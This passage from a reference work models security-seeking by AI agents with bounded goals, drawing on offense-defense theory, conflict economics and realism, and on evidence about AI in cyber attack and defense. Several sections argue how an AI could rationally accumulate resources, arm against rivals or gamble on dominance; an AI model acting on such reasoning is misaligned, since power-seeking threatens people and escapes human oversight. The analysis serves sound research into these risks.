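Even a correctly measured ratio may change as both sides invest more. Lynn-Jones, whose definition uses the 3:1 example above, treats the ratio as fixed, so $6 million of attacking forces would just overcome $2 million of defenses. Garfinkel and Dafoe saw no reason for the ratio to stay fixed in general. They found that increasing investment by both sides may first help the attacker and then the defender, a pattern they call OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

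In one model of a ground invasion, a border has ten points where an attacker might strike, and each side can place at most one unit of force at each point. To break through, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at that point, and only the force beyond that gets through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With one unit on each side, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point, and 0.8 units of the attacking force get through. This rises to 1.2 units when each side has two or three, then falls to 0.8 with four and zero with five. France had left part of the route from Germany without a strong line of forts in 1940, partly because of the cost, and the German plan used the gap.

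The other model concerns flaws in software. Let there be *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and fixes *D*, each searching at random. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, so the expected number is

*A* · (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can use 9. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90, the attacker can again use only 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker can use none.

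Four conditions are enough to produce this pattern. First, a defender must be able to hold any point it fully covers. Second, with enough investment, it must be able to fully cover every point. Third, until it does, there must be gaps an attacker can exploit. Fourth, exploiting one gap must be enough for the attack to achieve something. Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors miss and eventually interfere with each other. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty, so the target is worse off when both sides invest more.

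The software model also applies to two AI systems that keep accumulating resources. Each has 100 flaws, and each searches its own code and its rival's equally hard. If both find 10 flaws in each system, each holds 9 usable flaws in the other. If one of them, purely from caution, improves its tools until it finds 90 while the other still finds 10, its rival holds only 1 usable flaw against it, but it holds 81 against its rival. The rival would be foolish not to respond, even though the cautious system only got better at finding flaws.

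If the neighbor does respond and both agents grow together, the danger to each rises until they have found half the flaws, then falls. They therefore have a reason to agree on a limit early, but past that point each has a reason to continue until its defenses are complete.

An agent can complete its defenses only if the number of things it must defend stays fixed. The car itself has a small perimeter, but the computers, power lines and copies that protect it also need protection, and each new one adds flaws. If both agents double their searching but their growth also doubles each one's flaws, 25 usable flaws become 50, and neither agent is closer to completing its defenses. An agent would be safer covering a small perimeter thoroughly than continuing to extend it.

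### The arms race ratio

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers attackers who learn to defeat the defenses they meet, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe's attackers only search for gaps. If a defender is good at detecting intruders, Bono's attacker invests in evading detection, and if the defender is good at sorting through alarms, the attacker sets off thousands of them. Each unit of defense is therefore worth less as the attacker's AI improves, and Bono calls this loss the adversarial discount.

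To compare the two sides, Bono defines an arms race ratio *R*. It is the increase in the chance of a breach from one more unit of attack, divided by the decrease from one more unit of defense. Below 1, the next unit does more for the defender, and above 1 it does more for the attacker. Let *a* and *d* be the two sides' investments, *h*(*a*) the strength of the attack, *δ*(*a*) the effectiveness of each unit of defense, and *s* the quality of the warning signals the defender works with. Then

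*R* = *h*′(*a*)(1 + *δ*(*a*)*ds*) / (*h*(*a*)*δ*(*a*)*s*) + |*δ*′(*a*)|*d* / *δ*(*a*)

The first part comes from stronger attacks and the second from wearing down the defenses. Suppose the attacker is only starting to use AI (*a* = 0) and *h*, *δ* and *s* all equal 1. Suppose also that a small further investment strengthens its attacks at a rate of 0.5 per unit and wears down the defenses at a rate of 0.25. Then *R* is 0.5 + 0.75*d*. With no AI defenses, *R* is 0.5, which is comfortably in the defender's favor. With one unit of defense, it rises to 1.25.

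The unit of defense still lowered the chance of a breach, so adding it was not a mistake. But the defender's advantage at the margin shrinks as it invests, partly because there is more defense for the attacker to wear down. This looks like the opposite of what Garfinkel and Dafoe found, mostly because they assume the defender can eventually fix the last flaw, while Bono assumes it never can. Under fairly mild conditions, Bono's race has a single equilibrium that both sides approach from any starting point, although they spend heavily there if the discount is steep.

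Bono's main result is about an agent that defends many systems. If a warning from one system improves detection on all the others, *R* does not depend on the number of systems. If the systems don't share warnings and the defender spreads its effort more thinly as their number grows, the protection of each one approaches zero. Copies of one AI might be very good at sharing warnings, but they would also share flaws. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show in a theoretical model that when many AI agents run on the same underlying model, adding more agents cannot reduce the risk of a failure that affects them all.

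### Does AI help cyber attackers or defenders?

Cybersecurity is the best place to test these ideas, because both sides already use AI and leave records. Scholars have tended to think that cyberspace favors attack, though *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found no consensus. Slayton doubted the usual view in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* and studied Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. A Belfer Center policy brief based on that work concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders. Much of the attackers' apparent advantage came from their simpler goals and from defenders' poor management.

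The *International AI Safety Report 2026* left open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Both can use the same abilities, and AI has contributed to faster and larger attacks, but its effect on their frequency is unknown. Checking the quality of AI tools is hard, which also slows down defenders in critical sectors, where a mistake could be disastrous, while attackers can tolerate unreliable tools.

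The most encouraging evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave 13 large American organizations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk compared them mainly with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The organizations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the comparison group, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.4%. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%.

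These results are encouraging for defense, but they have limits. The share of flaws that were exploited fell largely because many more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk could see that vendors had issued fixes but not whether users had installed them. Most importantly, Anthropic gave the defenders a head start with a tool that few others had, so the study is better evidence about cases where defenders have the stronger AI than about cases where both sides have the same one.

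Heldt and colleagues came closer to answering that second question by testing the same AI systems on both attack and repair. They used five software environments with flaws whose solutions were not public, so the systems could not rely on memorized solutions. Attack scores were higher in three environments and repair scores in two. The gap was sometimes wide. In one environment, attack averaged 0.60 out of 1 and repair averaged 0.08. Four of the seven systems did better at attack and three at repair. Repair scores were higher on two sets of cryptographic problems.

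Some repairs were also incomplete. After a defender had stopped the original exploit, another one worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. The averages deserve little weight because the sample was small, the researchers picked software they knew well, and they scored the two tasks by different criteria. The variation between environments is more informative, and suggests that there may be no single balance between cyber offense and defense for AI to shift.

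One reason for pessimism is that attackers can now go after obscure systems that were once too much trouble to break into. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes this point and cites recent work suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. The paper's title also illustrates the problem of distinguishability. If good defense requires agents that can hack, neither hacking skill nor the owner's assurances can prove to a neighbor whether the owner plans to attack.

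The 2026 evidence reasonably supports either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading. The optimistic reading is that software has a limited supply of flaws, defenders can search their own code first, and Glasswing shows the supply beginning to shrink. The pessimistic reading is that attackers adapt, repairs fail, and new code keeps adding flaws. Glasswing is the stronger evidence about real software, but it depended on a company deciding which side would get the tool first, and two rival AI systems would have nobody to make that decision for them.

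Nagaraj and Lee take the pessimistic side, at least for rare disasters that nobody can undo, but they distinguish between two ways of defending. Detection loses value as attackers improve, so a defender has to keep putting resources into it. Removing a dangerous capability altogether works against every future attacker, however skilled. Their numbers are only illustrative, but the distinction matters for an agent with something small to protect. Such an agent needs more resources every time its rivals get better if it relies on spotting intruders, but it may not need any more if it can cut the connection they would use.

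## How much would an agent spend on defense instead of on its goal?

An agent that keeps improving its defenses has fewer resources left for its goal. Economists study this trade-off with models of conflict, in which each party divides limited resources between producing goods and fighting over them. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) quotes Vilfredo Pareto, who wrote in 1906 that people put their efforts either into producing goods or into appropriating what others have produced. Economists then paid little attention to appropriation for most of the century. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), a survey of the field, largely credits Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman with reviving the subject from about 1990.

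In these models, "arms" means anything that helps an agent take output or keep it, including fences, missiles and hacking tools. This treats defense crudely, and a later model separates it from attack.

### Guns and butter

The central piece of the theory is the contest success function, a formula that turns each side's spending on arms into its share of a prize or its chance of winning it. The most common version gives agent *i*, which spends *g*ᵢ on arms, the share

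*p*ᵢ = *g*ᵢᵐ / Σ *g*ⱼᵐ

where the sum runs over all the agents. The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the contest, or how much a lead in arms is worth. If one agent has twice its rival's arms, it gets 59% of the prize when *m* is 0.5, 67% when *m* is 1, and 80% when *m* is 2. Another way to think of *m* is as a measure of how little luck matters.

Now give each of *n* agents a budget *R*. Each spends *g* on arms and turns the rest into output, and all the output goes into a common pot that the contest then distributes. Agent *i* receives

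*U*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ · Σ (*R* − *g*ⱼ)

One more unit of arms raises the agent's share of the pot. It also takes a unit of output out of the pot, and the agent would have received a fraction *p*ᵢ of that unit. The agent therefore stops arming when

(∂*p*ᵢ/∂*g*ᵢ) · Σ (*R* − *g*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ

If everyone spends the same amount *g*, each share is 1/*n*, the pot holds *n*(*R* − *g*), and an extra unit of arms raises the share by *m*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*g*). Substituting these and simplifying leaves *m*(*n* − 1)(*R* − *g*) = *g*, so

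*g* = *m*(*n* − 1)*R* / (1 + *m*(*n* − 1))

With *m* = 1, two agents each spend half their budget on arms, and five agents each spend four-fifths. If *R* is 100, each of the two ends up with 50 and each of the five with 20. The spending gets them nothing, because they would have had equal shares without any arms. But they cannot stay unarmed, because an agent with even the smallest amount of arms would capture the entire pot from unarmed rivals.

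The result that each agent arms more when it has more rivals depends on the total at stake growing as agents join. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, compares this model with one in which the agents fight over a fixed prize. In the fixed-prize model, with *m* = 1 and a prize of 100, each agent spends 25 when there are two agents and 16 when there are five, although their combined spending rises from 50 to 80.

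### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have more reason to fight hard. Suppose one agent has 120 units, the other has 80, and *m* is 1. In the basic model, each spends 50 on arms, which is 42% of the rich agent's budget and 63% of the poor one's. The remaining 100 units go into the pot and each agent takes half, so they end up with equal wealth. A very poor agent could not match the richer one's spending, and Hirshleifer found that the richer side pulls ahead if the contest is decisive enough.

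*Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Stergios Skaperdas, 1992) found a similar paradox with skill: other things being equal, an agent with more productive resources has less power. A more productive agent gives up more output for each unit of arms, so it acquires fewer of them. If one agent is four times as productive as its rival and *m* is 1, the rival acquires twice as many arms and wins two-thirds of the time. An AI system that was excellent at production could be in the same position, unless its skill also made it better at fighting.

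People in laboratory experiments behave somewhat as these models predict. *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) describes a 1998 experiment by Yvonne Durham, Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith in which pairs of people divided their resources between production and appropriation. When the experimenters made appropriation more effective, people produced less. In some versions of the contest, the income gap between the richer and poorer members of a pair also became smaller than the gap they started with.

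### When can an order without a ruler last?

Economists use "anarchy" to mean a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Such a system can be orderly. Hirshleifer's examples are gold miners fighting off claim jumpers, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, and male elephant seals competing for females. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) found that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, meaning *m* is low enough, and if everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may collapse into a scramble in which nobody holds territory, or give way to a hierarchy.

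Both conditions matter for agents with bounded goals, because the output such an agent needs is in effect its survival minimum. With *R* = 100 and *m* = 1, each agent in the basic model ends up with 100/*n*. If each needs 10, ten agents can just meet their needs, but with eleven, each would get only about 9. Even very modest goals could therefore fail if there were many agents and all of them tried to maximize their share.

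The effect of decisiveness is less certain. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) puts Hirshleifer's breaking point at a value of *m* above 1, but finds that groups can remain stable beyond it. Group members free-ride on one another's fighting, so the group fights less. Copies of one AI system that shared a single goal might not free-ride, which would make a world of such groups more like Hirshleifer's original model.

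### What changes when the agents need only a little

Agents in the basic model are greedy, meaning they always want more output. Suppose instead that each agent needs only an amount *T* and has no use for more. The outcome then depends on whether the contest divides the pot or gives all of it to one winner. The results for capped goals in the rest of this section are this reference's own calculations, not taken from the literature.

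Suppose first that two agents with *R* = 100, *T* = 10 and *m* = 1 are in a contest that divides the pot. If neither arms, each receives 100, ten times what it needs. Neither could do better, so staying unarmed is an equilibrium, and this holds whenever *R* is at least *T*. It is also an equilibrium for both to spend the same amount on arms, up to 90 each, because each still ends up with at least 10. But if the agents even slightly prefer to buy fewer arms, only the unarmed equilibrium remains.

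Now suppose that the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing. As long as the pot holds at least 10, an agent no longer cares how large it is, only about its own chance of winning. Each unit of surplus output is worthless to it, while each unit of arms improves its odds a little. Both agents therefore shift resources into arms until the pot has shrunk to exactly 10:

200 − 2*g* = 10, so *g* = 95

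At that point, one more unit of arms would raise an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 50.3%, but would leave the winner with only 9 units of output. Spending one unit less would lower the agent's chance of winning and add output it does not want. So each agent spends 95 units on arms, compared with 50 for greedy agents, and still has only a 50% chance of success.

In general, each of two agents spends *g* = *R* − *T*/2 on arms, so agents with more modest goals spend more. Reducing *T* from 10 to 1 raises spending to 99.5. Decisiveness barely matters, because an agent that gains nothing from surplus output will give it up for any improvement in its odds. With *m* = 0.1, greedy agents would spend only about 9 each, while modest agents with *T* = 10 would still spend 95.

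Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that dividing a prize and gambling for it are equivalent for agents that care only about the average amount they receive. They are not equivalent for an agent with a capped goal. If it needs 10, a certain 100 guarantees success, while an even chance of 200 or nothing leaves a 50% chance of failure. We can therefore infer little from the modesty of the goal until we know whether losing means having less or losing everything. Rival AI systems might face an all-or-nothing conflict if the winner could delete the loser, or if they disagreed about something indivisible, such as the color of a particular car.

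### A small chance that the rival is greedy

Suppose a modest agent thinks its rival might be greedy. If the contest divides the pot, staying unarmed is no longer safe, because a greedy rival with any arms at all would take everything. Even a tiny chance that the rival is greedy gives the agent a reason to arm, if it has no better use for its surplus.

A modest agent needs very few arms, though. A greedy rival wants output, and each unit it spends on arms shrinks the pot. If the rival knows it faces a modest agent, in equilibrium the rival spends 10 on arms and the modest agent spends about 0.56. The modest agent receives about 5% of a pot of 189, which is the 10 it needs. If each agent instead has a one-in-ten chance of being greedy and neither knows the other's type, a modest agent spends about 0.8.

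If the winner takes everything, the modest agent becomes the more heavily armed of the two:

| Who meets whom | Arms if the contest divides output | Arms if the winner takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 50 each | 50 each |
| Two modest agents | 0 each | 95 each |
| A modest agent and a greedy one | Modest 0.56, greedy 10 | Modest 100, greedy 41 |

In the bottom right cell, the modest agent produces nothing, spends its whole budget on arms, and plans to rely on its rival's output. It wins 71% of the time. The greedy agent spends less on arms because it wants there to be a lot of output to win. An observer who judged the two by their arsenals would conclude that the modest agent was the aggressor.

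Some of the pressure to arm comes from the formula itself. In the basic contest success function, only the ratio of the two sides' arms matters, so zero arms against any positive amount means total defeat. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared this with a version in which the difference between them matters. An agent with arms *g* facing a rival with arms *h* then gets the share

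1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*h* − *g*)))

where *k* measures how much a lead of one unit is worth. An unarmed agent keeps something under this formula. If *k* is 0.05, a greedy rival facing an unarmed agent would spend about 39 on arms and then stop, because further arms would cost it more output than they captured. The unarmed agent would be left with 20, which is twice what it needs. In general it keeps 1/*k*, so a modest agent can safely do without arms if 1/*k* is at least *T*.

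This formula is more plausible than the ratio version when natural obstacles, such as distance or difficult terrain, protect even a defenseless target. The ratio version seems more accurate for a computer with no password.

### Walls instead of weapons

In the models so far, arms protect an agent only by taking from others. Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995) separates offensive weapons from fortifications. Its model allows an equilibrium in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and everyone's property is completely secure. This is close to what a security seeker would want.

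Duffy and Kim use a related model that shows how walls can end predation. Each person chooses to be a producer or a predator. Producers divide their time between production and defense, and *D* is the ratio of time spent on defense to time spent on production. Predators have effectiveness *θ*, and *P* is the number of predators per producer. The producers together keep the fraction

1 / (1 + *θP*/*D*)

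of what they make. Dividing the output among the members of each group shows that a producer ends up with *D*/*θ* times as much as a predator does. If *D* is greater than *θ*, production pays better and nobody wants to be a predator. When *θ* is 0.25, producers need to spend just over a fifth of their time on defense to reach that point. When *θ* is 1, they need just over half, so how expensive full security is depends on the offense-defense balance.

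But each producer has a reason to cut back on defense once the predators have gone, so without coordination some people remain predators. Duffy and Kim tested this with groups of ten people over 30 rounds, using *θ* = 3.4. The model predicts that about 77% of people will be predators and that producers will spend 77% of their time on defense. The groups came fairly close, but producers often defended too little, which encouraged more people to become predators. In a few rounds of one session, everybody was a predator, so nobody produced anything.

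Duffy and Kim then added an eleventh player, who earned the same as a producer and set the level of defense for all of them. These groups almost eliminated predation but spent a large part of their time on defense. Some of the players in charge tried lowering defense, hoping that everyone would still produce peacefully, but this had little success.

Agents with bounded goals could find it easier to deter predation than Duffy and Kim's volunteers did. An agent with 100 units that needs only 10 can put 90 into walls without giving up anything it values. Its *D* is then 9, which makes predation unattractive for any *θ* below 9. It also has no temptation to cut back later, since it has no use for the extra output. In the winner-take-all contest, modest agents spend 95 on weapons because the surplus is worthless to them, but here they would spend it on walls that threaten nobody.

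This works only if the agent can buy protection that does not also help it attack, and as the discussion of distinguishability showed, computing power and money do not fit that description well. Even purely defensive protection can harm others. Bono argues that cyber attackers look for targets that best combine weak defenses with high value, so strengthening one organization's defenses partly diverts attackers to others. If that is right, each defender spends too much on its own protection because it ignores this harm. Bono presents this as an extension of the model's logic and does not formally derive it.

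### Armed, but not fighting

An agent that spends heavily on arms does not necessarily use them. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey, two agents first choose their arms and then negotiate over how to divide the output, and either can start a war if the talks fail. They have reason to settle because war usually destroys some of what they are fighting over, and cautious agents would rather avoid the gamble. War can also leave the winner with a poor mix of resources, such as plenty of land and nobody to farm it.

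Agents with capped goals have especially strong reason to avoid a gamble. If two modest agents have at least 20 units of output between them, a settlement can guarantee each the 10 it needs, whereas a war gives each only a chance of getting them. But if both expect to fight and each spends 95 on arms, just 10 units remain between them, too little to satisfy both. Preparing for a winner-take-all war can therefore use up the output that would have made a settlement possible.

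Settling also does not mean disarming, since arms improve an agent's position in the negotiations. If the two sides divide output according to their chances of winning a war, they buy exactly as many arms as they would if they expected to fight. If they instead split equally whatever they save by avoiding war, each spends

*φmR* / (*φm* + 1)

where *φ* is the fraction of output that a war would leave intact. With *m* = 1 and a war that would destroy half of everything, this comes to a third of the budget instead of a half. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against threats could reduce arming even among agents with no common authority, by making the division depend less on who would win a fight. Skaperdas and Vaidya likewise stress that the costs of conflict vary a great deal with law, governance and culture.

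Even greedy agents can sometimes coexist without arms. *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* models two agents who can dispute only part of their combined output, because the rest is secure. Unarmed peace can then be an equilibrium, depending on how destructive war would be, how much of the output is secure, and how the agents' resources are initially distributed.

Caring about the future can make peace harder to keep. In a two-period version of the fixed-prize contest, Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that the loser of a war disappears, so the winner no longer has to spend resources on arms. If both periods matter equally and *m* is 1, two evenly matched agents prefer war unless it would destroy at least 20% of the resources. For an agent whose achievement has to last for millions of years, winning a war would save many more periods of arms spending.

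### Where AI agents don't fit the models

The trade-off between guns and butter applies when each unit of resources can serve only one of the two purposes, but computing power can serve both. An agent that built up computing power purely to pursue its goal would also gain the means to attack, so its spending on arms could look low while its ability to attack was high.

The basic model also makes the strong assumption that everything an agent makes goes into a common pot, which every rival wants and can try to take. Most rivals don't care whether one car stays red, although they might want its steel or the land under the garage. An agent whose possessions are of little use to others needs less protection than these calculations suggest.

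Nobody knows what *m* would be in a conflict between AI systems. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their survey, they knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions, even for human conflicts. Modelers usually keep *m* at or below 1, partly because at higher values the equations may have no stable solution in which each side settles on a definite level of arms. If finding a single flaw let one system take complete control of another, a system with a small lead could win almost everything. That would be closer to the conditions under which Hirshleifer expected anarchy to break down.

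Perhaps the most serious problem is treating each agent's budget as fixed, since an AI system and its rivals could build more computers or copy themselves. In the earlier example of two agents dividing a pot, the modest agent might want to be sure of its 10 units even if its rival puts everything into arms. It would then have to spend 13 of its own 100 units against a rival with 100, and 40 against a rival with 200. If the rival had more than about 202, no amount of spending would be enough. The modest agent would then have to grow as well, although its goal had not changed and nobody had attacked it.

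## Can an agent ever have enough security?

An agent that must grow whenever a rival grows may never be able to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think a very capable AI would not stop even without a rival in sight. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they argue that if the AI wants to defend even one thing "until the end of time", it will prefer to spend all the universe's remaining resources on defenses. Even if nothing on Earth threatened it, aliens might arrive millions of years from now.

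Most states have rivals much closer than that, yet they spend only a small part of their income on their armies. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether states stop there because they have enough security or because they can't get more.

### Two kinds of realism

Realists explain relations among states mainly by power and the lack of any authority above them. Defensive realists, such as Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser, hold that a state can usually be secure with limited power and that seeking much more provokes opposition. Offensive realists, led by John Mearsheimer, hold that a state is safe only when it dominates its rivals.

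Snyder (2002) points out in *Mearsheimer's World* that Waltz and Mearsheimer reach these opposite conclusions from nearly the same assumptions. Both assume that there is no world government, great powers can attack one another, nobody can be certain of anyone's intentions, and states care most about survival. Snyder thinks Mearsheimer also tacitly assumes that states value security very highly. Security here can be defined as the probability that nobody will violate a state's core interests over some reasonable period. A state will seek more of it until the next increment is worth less than whatever else it could have used the resources for, and Waltz's states reach that point early.

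An agent that cares only about a red car has nothing else to spend resources on, so this reason to stop accumulating security mostly disappears. That makes the agent more like Mearsheimer's states than Waltz's, even though its goal is small.

*A Calculus of Power*, by Gowan, summarizes two reasons Mearsheimer gives for why states keep seeking power. A state can't know how large a lead over its neighbors would make it safe, and it can't predict what they will be able to do in a decade or two. Both problems seem worse for AI systems, whose abilities can change within months. But according to Snyder, Mearsheimer's states expand only when the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks and risks, and a state is satisfied once it dominates its region, though it still tries to prevent an equal from arising elsewhere. Mearsheimer considers the United States the only modern state to have achieved regional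 dominance.

Glaser replies that pursuing power can make a state less secure. *Interpreting the Actions of Giants* gives three examples of arms races that left the state less safe than the alternatives would have: Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War, Japan's with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to build multiple-warhead missiles from the 1970s. Wide oceans and nuclear weapons can also let a weaker state protect itself against a stronger one. The abstract of *The Security Dilemma Revisited* adds that states always lack a ruler above them, but their prospects of being highly secure vary widely. The lack of a ruler therefore can't by itself make the demand for security endless.

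Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, answers that even if Glaser's theory is right, the first state to follow it would still have reckless neighbors. A reckless neighbor may start a war it is bound to lose, and the first state's allies may not arrive in time. He concludes that the first state would be safest if it were much stronger than everyone else, and that it should seriously consider preventive war against a rising rival. But he concedes that reckless rivals would probably feel more threatened by this and become more aggressive.

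The historical record does not settle the dispute. Snyder notes that four of Mearsheimer's six cases (Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union) are about as aggressive a group of states as one could find. Mearsheimer also interprets Germany's peaceful decades after 1871 as waiting for a better opportunity. If every quiet period is interpreted this way, none can be evidence against the theory.

### The yearly chance of loss

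Part of the disagreement comes from leaving "secure" without a number. One way to supply it is a hazard rate *h*, the chance each year that the agent loses what it protects. If *h* is small and constant, the probability that the achievement survives for *T* years is

*S* = e^(−*hT*)

| Chance of loss each year | Survives 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
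| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 billion | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99% |

A government that looks 20 years ahead would be satisfied with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which gives it a 99.8% chance of surviving that period. An agent that wants its car to stay red for 10,000 years would probably fail at the same yearly risk. The length of Snyder's "reasonable" period therefore matters a great deal. States may seem easy to satisfy partly because their leaders don't plan thousands of years ahead.

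If the hazard changes over time, *hT* becomes the sum of the hazards in all the years, and the probability of lasting forever is

*S*(∞) = e^(−∫*h*(*t*) d*t*)

The probability of protecting something forever is above zero only if the total hazard over all time is finite. Any constant hazard, however small, adds up to infinity, so no fixed level of defense can protect anything forever.

Even if the risk of losing an achievement keeps falling, it may not fall fast enough to give the achievement any chance of lasting forever. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year for the first thousand years, which adds up to 0.1, and halves in each later thousand years. The total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2, so the achievement has an 82% chance of lasting forever. Suppose instead that the second thousand years are half as dangerous as the first, the third a third as dangerous,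 the fourth a quarter, and so on. This total grows without limit, so the achievement has a 24% chance of surviving a billion years and a 12% chance of surviving a trillion, but no chance of lasting forever.

If some part of the hazard can never be removed, an agent trying to defend something until the end of time has zero probability of success whatever it does. If that goal is all it cares about, it gains nothing from building defenses. It has a reason to build them only if it thinks the total hazard over all time might be finite.

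Suppose an agent instead values every extra year. With a constant hazard *h*, it can expect its achievement to last 1/*h* years, so each halving of the risk doubles the expected duration. Its goal involves only one car but has no upper limit in time, so strictly speaking it is unbounded.

### When more resources bring more danger

So far the hazard has depended only on time. But accumulating resources can lower one hazard while raising another, because rivals may take alarm and attack. For illustration, suppose an agent with *r* units of resources faces a yearly hazard of

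*h*(*r*) = *A*/*r* + *Br*

The first term covers accidents and attackers who would strike regardless of the agent's growth, and it shrinks as the agent's defenses grow. The second covers rivals who attack because they see the agent's growth as a threat. Let *A* be 100 in a million and *B* be 1 in a million.

| Resources | Outside hazard, per million | Alarm hazard, per million | Total, per million | Survives 10,000 years |
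|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 36% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 78% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 82% |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 78% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 36% |

The agent is safest with 10 units. With 100 it is no safer than with 1. In general, the agent stops when another unit would raise the alarm hazard by as much as it lowered the outside hazard, which happens at

*r** = √(*A*/*B*)

and leaves a total hazard of 2√(*AB*). As before, the value the agent places on its goal makes no difference, and the agent would stop at this point even if resources were free.

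The two schools of realism differ partly over how large *A* and *B* are. Mearsheimer's reckless neighbors make *A* larger. If *A* is four times as large, the agent does best with 20 units, but its total hazard still doubles to 40 in a million. If reckless neighbors are also more easily alarmed, making *B* four times as large, the agent does best with the original 10 units and faces a hazard of 80 in a million. Reckless neighbors therefore justify more accumulation only if growth doesn't provoke them too much.

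In this model, an agent that reassures its rivals will accumulate more. If it makes its growth only a quarter as alarming, for example by buying clearly defensive equipment, its safest level rises to 20 units and its hazard falls by half. If nothing it did alarmed anybody, *B* would be zero and the agent would never have a reason to stop accumulating.

### Gambling on dominance

In the model, more power always causes more alarm, but in reality the alarm might fade once an agent is far enough ahead. Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, gives two reasons why other major powers had mostly not armed or formed alliances to balance against the United States. The American lead was so large that balancing would probably have failed, and most of those powers believed the United States was no threat to them. Glaser thought the second reason was essential in Europe's case.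 If European states had believed the United States wanted to control them, its power would probably not have discouraged them from uniting against it.

Dominating its rivals might make an agent safer than stopping at 10 units, but it would first have to get through a period in which rivals were frightened and could still stop it. Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of ending in the agent's destruction and otherwise removes all danger. An agent that stays at 10 units survives *T* years with probability e^(−*T*/50,000), which is above 80% for about the first 11,000 years. If the agent wants its achievement to last longer than that, attempting dominance gives it better odds.

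With a long enough horizon, the agent would accept even a 90% chance of destruction in an attempt at dominance. The attempt becomes worthwhile if the achievement has to last more than about 115,000 years. These figures assume that dominance is perfectly safe and that the agent's only alternative is to stay as it is forever. If dominance still left a hazard of 10 in a million, both periods would double. Even so, an agent that wants only to be left alone could try to dominate its rivals if it planned far enough ahead, and rivals that knew its horizon would have good reason to fear it.

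### What would make an agent stop?

**A time limit** on the goal greatly reduces the demand for security. If the car has to stay red for only 100 years, staying at 10 units gives the agent a 99.8% chance of success, so any attempt at dominance with more than a 0.2% chance of disaster would be a mistake. A time limit also limits how far away useful resources can be, because nothing travels faster than light. A probe can't reach a star more than 50 light-years away and send anything home within 100 years.

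This limit comes from physics, so it holds however capable the agent becomes. But it doesn't protect anyone nearby, because more than a thousand stars, including our own, lie within 50 light-years.

**Discounting** means giving less weight to the future, and it might seem to set a similar limit. Bostrom's point about impatient agents, made in a footnote, was that it does not. Suppose an agent discounts at a yearly rate *δ*, and a probe launched at time *t* costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* after a delay of *L* years. The benefit divided by the cost, both at present value, is

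*b*e^(−*δ*(*t* + *L*)) / (*c*e^(−*δt*)) = (*b*/*c*) · e^(−*δL*)

The launch date *t* cancels out, so if launching a probe is worthwhile today, launching a similar one in a hundred million years looks worthwhile too.

The remaining factor, e^(−*δL*), which Bostrom treats as a constant, can still matter. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the benefit must be at least 2.7 times the cost if the delay is 100 years, and about 22,000 times the cost if it is 1,000 years.

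For an agent that guards a single place, the delay also grows with distance. Material from *d* light-years away takes at least *d* years to bring home. A fort at that distance protects home only from attackers who would have needed at least *d* more years to get there. Each step outward therefore helps later than the one before, so even a small fixed downside to each step would eventually make the agent stop. Bostrom's argument works better for an agent that values distant resources where they are, such as one that makes paperclips.

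Discounting also makes safety less valuable. With a discount rate of 1% and a yearly hazard of 1 in 10,000, cutting the hazard to a tenth would add less than 1% to the total value of a steady stream of red-car years. But discounting restrains expansion less when expansion takes few resources. If probes build themselves from material that the agent has no other use for, *c* may be practically zero, and even a tiny benefit would justify expanding. A high discount rate may still prevent the first launch, and Bostrom acknowledges in another footnote that a very high one could strongly discourage a singleton from investing in new technology.

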